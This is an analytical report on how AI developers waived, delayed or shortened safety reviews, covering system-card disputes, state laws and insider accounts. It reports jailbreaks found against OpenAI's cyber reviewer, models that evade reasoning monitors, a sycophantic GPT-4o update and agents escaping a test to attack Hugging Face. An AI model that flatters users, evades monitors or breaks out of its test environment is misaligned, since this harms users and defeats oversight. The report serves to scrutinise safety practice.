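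| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Openness about risk assessments | None, though an adviser said xAI had run tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Same day | California law: follow your own framework | The framework's wording was "ambiguous" |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Same day | California law: follow your own framework | "Confident" that it complied |

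Critics complained in 2025 that safety reports were missing. Developers published their 2026 reports on launch day, and critics argued about the contents instead. Five releases are too few to establish a trend, but if there is one, a California law that took effect in January 2026 would help explain it.

### Three launches without a report

Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model. At the White House in July 2023, it had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, including safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. Two weeks after the launch, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, could find no such report. Google told them it had tested the model before release, but didn't answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it too.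 Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. It may have dropped an outside test this time, or it may have preferred not to comment. It published a model card about a week after the article.

The promises that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, so a company could publish weeks after launch and still claim to have kept its word. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's first release.

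xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no answer when she asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

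xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after launch. This delay seems more serious than Google's, because Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's own draft framework, according to the SaferAI study. For six weeks, users had a model whose results might have called for stronger safeguards, and only xAI could know whether they did.

OpenAI had a different reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. It didn't class the model as a frontier model, so it considered a card unnecessary. The day after the launch, OpenAI announced the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* and promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The classification may have been right, since OpenAI had already released stronger reasoning models with full cards. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as better at coding than GPT-4.5, which did have a card. The framework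 gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't say how much weaker a model must be to fall outside the term, so a company can avoid publishing a report by not classing its model as a frontier model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint. The complaint matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

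1. For a model with High cyber ability, the framework lists this requirement: "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model that pursues goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and deployed it inside the company.
3. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company conceded that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".
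4. OpenAI had therefore released the model without safeguards that its framework required.

OpenAI replied in the same system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

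The phrase appears in the column of the framework's table that describes the risk. There, OpenAI writes that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get round technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The next column, which lists what OpenAI must do, does not include that condition. In a later table, the row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this applies even to models without long-range autonomy, so OpenAI would have owed a report for every model it had treated as High in biology since July 2025. But because the row is about autonomy, OpenAI can say that it applies only to autonomous models.

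The critics have the better case on the framework's wording, though the framework is untidy enough to make OpenAI's account of its intentions believable. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the passage "doesn’t look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, writing on behalf of the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him.

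Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also reports in its own card that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis. Making such discoveries is not the same as planning and carrying out an attack alone, but it makes it harder to assume that the model lacked autonomy.

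OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to each ability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, either reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

The timing also counts against OpenAI, which published its reading of the rule on the day it needed it. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or was making an excuse. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have corrected the wording before the launch. In July 2026, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

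### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint this time concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's official framework under that law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

1. The framework sets three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation.
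2. Before accepting the remaining risk of a model, OpenAI writes, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
3. It adds that it will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch.
4. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September gave no tiers.
5. OpenAI had therefore failed, on each of the three occasions, to follow its published framework.

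OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It added that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

OpenAI's wording also leaves some room for the omission. It promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments, which may or may not include the tier. The omission hardly matters in cybersecurity and biology, because the upper tiers there match High and Critical. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology can work out that it is in Tier 3 for cybersecurity and Tier 2 for biology.

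Nobody can do the same for loss of control, because the *Preparedness Framework* has no matching category. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Astra's reasoning gave monitors substantially less information than its predecessor's, so readers probably needed this tier most. OpenAI published alignment tests for Astra, including Apollo's three-day study, and could argue that these were the promised details. The complaint shows that OpenAI left out its conclusion about loss of control, but not that it failed to assess the risk.

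Neither complaint has led to a public ruling that OpenAI broke SB 53. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists only two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance.

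### Complaints against Google and xAI

The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other developers. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

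Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that users had a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's results. This is plausible but unproven. If she is right, Google would have combined two forms of waiver by classing a new model as an update and reusing old results for it. Google's second answer suggests that it did run more tests, in which case it reviewed the model but had not published the results.

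In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only chats. Unless the rule had a written exception for coding models, xAI overruled an adverse result. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

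The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its cases can't show how often developers keep them. They do show that disputes are much shorter when a promise includes a numerical limit. Critics and OpenAI could argue at length about what a column in a table meant, but 71.9% is clearly above a limit of 50%.

### What developers concede in system cards

Developers have little reason to exaggerate their own shortcomings, so their admissions are strong evidence. Anthropic made the clearest one in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, writing that staff "under time pressure" had used the model to debug the software evaluating it. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's card for that model also contains several admissions.

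Some tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to separate them. OpenAI had already replaced its older tests for forbidden content because they were "relatively saturated". In cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to exceed the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so the results couldn't settle whether the model belonged in that category. The company rated it High as a precaution. Anthropic also relied on staff judgment when Opus 4.6 scored near the company's cutoff for automated research, but it decided that the model was below the cutoff.

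OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, because of "infrastructure challenges". The model scored 90% on those 34. Its score on all 40 would have been about 77% if it had failed the other six, and about 92% if it had passed them. The missing tasks didn't affect the model's classification, because OpenAI already treated it as High, but they could decide the classification of a model close to the threshold.

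OpenAI disclosed that it relied on safeguard tests run with earlier models instead of repeating them with the new one. Between December and January, two groups of red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the automated reviewer that blocks dangerous cyber requests, while it was attached to the earlier models. OpenAI judged that the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly", and acknowledged that it has since updated its policy on what to block.

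One group submitted 21 jailbreaks meant to work on any forbidden cyber request. Six worked on all the sample requests and 14 worked on most of them. The other group found 132 cases in which the reviewer should have blocked something and didn't. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that got forbidden answers to 78% of the test requests within 200 attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the jailbreaks its red-teamers had found were "not blocking and will be remediated", and decided to launch first and fix them afterwards. It had a real argument, since the reviewer was one of several layers and the company could still detect and ban attackers. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase "not blocking" what number or type of jailbreak would have stopped the launch, so, as with Astra's monitoring results, they can't tell whether OpenAI overruled an adverse result.

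### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how much outsiders were involved. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about its compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

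SB 53 therefore requires developers to publish a report and follow their own policies, but it makes a test compulsory only if the developer has promised it. The law still makes some waivers harder. Google's three-week delay and xAI's six-week delay would now be illegal for models above the computing limit. Whether the law covered GPT-4.1 would depend on how much computing OpenAI had used, regardless of how it labeled the model. Outsiders seldom know that figure. The dispute over Deep Think could easily happen again, because the law doesn't define "substantially modified".

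The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it makes their promises binding. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI now has two documents as well, and says its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the law. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore be harder to enforce today than in February.

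Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees the law's lack of detail as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to specify the best methods. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. Her model is accounting, where an independent expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

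Even if the developer in the base example were certain to receive the $1 million fine for skipping the check, the check would be worth only $3.88 million to it, far less than the $14 million cost of the delay. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same basic design. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose which tests to run. The penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations, which is still less than a few days' delay would cost in the example.

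Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit rule. An audit could reveal waivers that leave no public trace, such as a promised test that nobody ran, but it is only as strict as the standard the auditor applies. Gallagher points out that an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little.

These state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. It did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. OpenAI published a different proposal in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, that proposal would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal framework.

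The European Union's AI Act goes further than the three states' laws because it requires testing directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, document the results, and assess and reduce the risks they find. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, unless the "similarly safe or safer" rule applies.

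The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Most of the required documentation goes to regulators, not the public, so outsiders may learn less from the EU rules than from California's.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. In the base example, about a 2% chance of that fine would be enough to justify running the check, even for a developer that cared only about its own losses.

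## Accounts from staff, testers and internal documents

A system card may show that a test is missing, but people inside the company are more likely to know who dropped it and why. Staff, testers and internal documents have described seven such decisions since 2022. Six involve OpenAI, one of them jointly with its partner Microsoft, and the seventh involves Meta.

| Case | Who decided | Check affected | Reason given | Evidence |
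|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft, perhaps with the consent of OpenAI's chief executive | Approval by a joint safety board | Unknown | Press account based on insiders; testimony from a former employee |
| New GPT-4 features | Unknown | Approval of two features out of three | Unknown | Press account based on insiders |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly | Review by the joint safety board | The company's lawyers had allowed it | Sworn testimony from a senior executive |
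| GPT-4o | OpenAI's leaders | Tests for catastrophic risks, done in a week | A launch date in May 2024 | Three anonymous critics and one anonymous defender |
| o3 | OpenAI managers, not named | Time for safety tests | Competition | Eight anonymous people |
| Meta's products | Meta's management | Human review of most changes | Faster launches | Internal documents |
| OpenAI's 2026 models | OpenAI executives, not named | Monitoring of models during tests | Releasing on time | Emails and two employees |

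### The joint safety board

Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, and in 2021 the two companies created a process for reviewing powerful models together. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for a British government summit on AI safety. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review by the companies' Deployment Safety Board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff documented the model's risks, and what they had done about them, for the board. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product that used the model.

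Three disputes about this board became public through reporting on why OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. Most of the detail comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, based on her book about the company.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved it, according to Windows Central's summary of the Journal's account. One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a directors' meeting that Altman had attended. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI #12*, concluding from the same article that Altman allowed the test and didn't tell the directors about the breach.

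Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board evaluated it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't think the model was very dangerous but wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. The expected-cost formula leaves out the harm of setting a weak precedent. Skipping a check on a low-risk model may do almost no immediate harm, but it teaches staff that they can skip later checks.

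In a February 2023 statement included in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft mentioned chat tests in India that began in late 2020 with "earlier models". The statement predates the public claim about the safety board, so it doesn't answer that claim. Arguing that a limited test is not a "first release" would be weak if members of the public were using the model, because they can come to harm whatever the company calls the launch.

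In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The other two may have been held until they were approved, so this may not have been a waiver, and Altman may have made an honest mistake. But the directors were the only people who could overrule him, and they depended on him for information. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the directors had also voiced "extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness.

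The evidence is better for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In a video deposition heard in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the joint board. Hagey's article identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's.

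Zvi thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" in this case, and he may be right. The joint board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a written rule could sensibly have exempted a close variant. Murati described something worse than an exemption, because a colleague who thinks the lawyers have approved something is unlikely to ask whether it is safe.

Under cross-examination by Musk's lawyer, Altman answered the charge of dishonesty only in general terms, saying he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (DW). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety board. An earlier review by the law firm WilmerHale doesn't settle it either. The firm examined 30,000 documents and found "a breakdown in trust"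 between Altman and the directors, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

These accounts support one another less than they seem to. Before the firing, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, wrote a memo about Altman for the independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Zvi suspects that she was also a source for Hagey, so the memo, the article and the testimony could all depend largely on her. Murati now runs a competing company, which gives her a motive to criticise OpenAI. However, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes a grudge a less likely explanation.

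### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first big launch to which OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework*, and the company finished the framework's tests for catastrophic risks in one week. In a 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One of them complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

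Another anonymous source, a member of the team responsible for the tests, said a week was enough to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. Even the critics had expected the model to pass. Both sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough.

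OpenAI had prepared for the short schedule. Staff held practice runs in the weeks before they received the model and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is less than the $1 million that a day's delay costs in the base example.

The team member had also agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea because OpenAI could then change what it released in response to the tests without moving the launch date. But the plan could work only for problems that somebody recognised within the week, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

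The one-week figure covers only the tests for catastrophic risks. Outside red-teaming of GPT-4o began in March and continued after the May launch. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work.

Two former OpenAI employees described similar pressure under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had left in February, before these tests, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. If he is right, the pressure began before GPT-4o.

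### Days to test o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that some of the sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. They blamed the company in general, not a particular executive.

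The contrast with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. By 2025 OpenAI had automated many of its tests, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If automation lets a team do a month's testing in a day, the team can do as much in six days as it once did in six months. Automation works for question sets with a scoring rule, but much less well for expert red-teaming, because a biologist still needs time to learn how a new model behaves and to think of ways to misuse it.

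Two other complaints in the report are easier to judge because they don't depend on how long a test should take. One concerns fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised material. Testers do this to see how much the model could then help a determined attacker. OpenAI had committed to these tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. The company answered that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. Even if that is true, OpenAI's own commitment matters more here than a general standard.

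The other complaint is that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the final model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. The company could settle the question with little work by repeating a sample of the tests on the final model and publishing both sets of scores.

The accounts allege that OpenAI waived testing in three ways on the same schedule, by shortening some tests, omitting others and reusing results from checkpoints. After GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised more time for testing, but if the eight people are right, testers had no more time a year later. Apollo's three days with Astra in 2026 suggest that outside testers still have very little.

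### Meta's automated reviews

Meta decided to waive human review for a whole class of decisions instead of one launch at a time. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, published in May 2025 by the American public broadcaster NPR, Allyn and Bond reported that internal documents showed Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. These assessments cover privacy, harm to young people and the spread of false or violent content, so they differ from the dangerous-capability tests that a safety framework requires.

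Previously, human reviewers at Meta assessed nearly every change before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team then confirms that it has met them. Human reviewers assess the project if it involves new risks or if the team asks for their opinion. This is the clearest known case of a large AI developer setting a risk threshold below which it delegates approval, although Meta describes the threshold in words and doesn't give a figure.

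Meta said it automates only low-risk decisions and keeps human experts for new and complex ones. But according to internal documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create higher risks.

The 90% figure is not alarming in itself. If nine in ten changes are as minor as new fonts and button colours, human reviewers are wasting most of their time. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the AI system has little information about a project beyond the team's answers. If the team hasn't thought of a risk, its answers won't mention it, and the project won't reach a human reviewer who might have noticed it.

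Meta said it audits the automated decisions, which could work if the audits are large enough. If the system wrongly approves 1% of projects, an audit of 20 randomly chosen approvals would have an 18% chance of finding at least one mistake, and an audit of 100 would have a 63% chance. Auditors would also need to examine the product itself, because if they reviewed only the questionnaire, they would miss anything the team left out.

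### The 2026 emails

In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models while testing their abilities. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of the article, and DT Next carries a longer version. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

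This is unusually direct evidence of release pressure, because the executives themselves gave the schedule as their reason. They also wrote it in an email before the attack, so the evidence doesn't depend on memories after a disaster, when people may recall giving more warnings, and clearer ones, than they did.

The Times didn't name the executives and only paraphrased their answer, so readers can't see what else they wrote or whether they offered another solution. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved, but that doesn't mean Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

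OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. In the comments the Times published, he didn't dispute the emails.

It isn't clear that the executives broke a rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on what the company must do before a release, but the employees were worried about the tests themselves. A model with strong hacking abilities can do damage during an evaluation, so rushing the tests can create a risk that a release review would catch too late.

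Outside researchers told the Times that OpenAI had been slow to accept their warnings too. The security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that its researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. The outside researchers spoke under their own names and had no jobs at OpenAI to lose. Their complaints concerned ordinary security flaws, which supports the claim that OpenAI responded poorly to warnings but doesn't show that it waived a safety review.

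### Robinson's account of twelve launches

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models. After resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

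Robinson objects mainly to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI handled the known jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex this way. When a company does this routinely, postponing a fix no longer seems like an exception that needs to be justified. People Matters reports that Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

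OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had recently done both, which is evidence against the claim that it never puts caution first. But Robinson could still be right about the launches that went ahead.

Robinson's account is weak evidence for any particular waiver, because he criticises OpenAI's culture rather than a specific decision. But it may explain why particular waivers are so hard to find. If managers allow five days for testing before a launch, a test that needs three weeks is never scheduled, so nobody has to cancel it. Robinson's opinion is valuable because he knows what ordinary launches at OpenAI look like, but he had just resigned over the company's culture and is unlikely to remember its launches favourably.

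### How far to trust these accounts

The number of anonymous sources matters less than whether they got their information independently. Suppose each of the eight people who spoke about o3 had a 30% chance of being wrong about the testing time. If all eight had seen the schedule for themselves, the chance that they were all wrong would be about 1 in 15,000. If seven were repeating what the eighth had told them, the chance would still be 30%. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, though the newspaper may know.

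Statements that go against the speaker's own side deserve more weight. The man who defended the GPT-4o tests admitted that their schedule had been compressed. Campbell, who testified in Musk's case against OpenAI, conceded that the India model was not very dangerous and that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

Departing critics may exaggerate, but some employees with concerns stay silent. Current staff can lose their jobs for speaking out, and OpenAI used to make departing employees sign secrecy agreements under threat of losing their shares, according to Zvi. In June 2024 several current and former employees publicly asked AI companies to exempt staff from such agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. A lack of complaints from a company's staff is therefore weak evidence that its reviews go well.

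Nearly all these cases come from OpenAI, but this doesn't show that it waives more checks than its competitors. OpenAI has had an unusually public leadership crisis, several prominent resignations and a trial that put its executives under oath. Zvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, still considers OpenAI more responsible in its releases than Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Unleaked emails at those companies may be as bad as OpenAI's, or worse.

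No executive in the seven cases clearly released a model after a completed test had found it too dangerous. The complaints are about missing approvals, short schedules, weak monitoring and reviews that no longer involve a person. This could mean that executives hold a model back when a test finds it too dangerous, or that rushed reviews seldom reach that finding.

None of the sources counted the reviews that went normally, so these cases can't show how common waivers are. If insiders tell journalists about one in every two rushed reviews, the reports on GPT-4o and o3 would suggest about four rushed reviews at OpenAI over the two years. That would be 40% of the company's reviews if it ran 10 in that time, or 2% if it ran 200, including those for minor updates.

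## Findings after failures, and releases that were held back

In April 2025, OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT despite its own testers' doubts, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reviews in detail how this version reached the public.

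The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Specialists also spent time talking to the model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy by name. Although staff had been discussing that risk for some time, OpenAI's launch process included no test for it.

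OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the model because users had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

The A/B test was a poor check for this defect, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Suppose 10% of updates are sycophantic, and such a test approves 90% of those and 70% of sound ones. An update that passes then has a 12.5% chance of being sycophantic, up from 10% before the test. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. It therefore used much the same evidence, user approval, to train the model and to decide whether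 to release it. The specialists' unease came from a different source, which is a good reason to have given it more weight.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, which can also happen when a launch is split into parts.

OpenAI mentions no deadline in its review, so the case isn't clear evidence of release pressure. Whether the company overruled an adverse result is also debatable, because there was no pass mark for the testers' impressions. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.

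OpenAI promised to change this. It now treats hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is indirect or a matter of judgment and even when A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. The main promise will be hard for outsiders to check because they would need to know what the testers reported before each launch.

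OpenAI was able to reverse the release. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. By then, people had used the flawed version for several days, some of them for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch and promised to announce even subtle changes, but it didn't promise to fully review every small update.

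### Decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI explained in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards so the results would show what the models could really do. This is a sound reason, and Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models for the same purpose. But a developer that removes some safeguards needs to rely more on the others, and OpenAI's monitoring had gaps.

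OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It acknowledged in August that it did not monitor every training run or other use of a model that involved tools. It also concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. OpenAI therefore already had a suitable safeguard but wasn't using it where its models had the fewest other restrictions.

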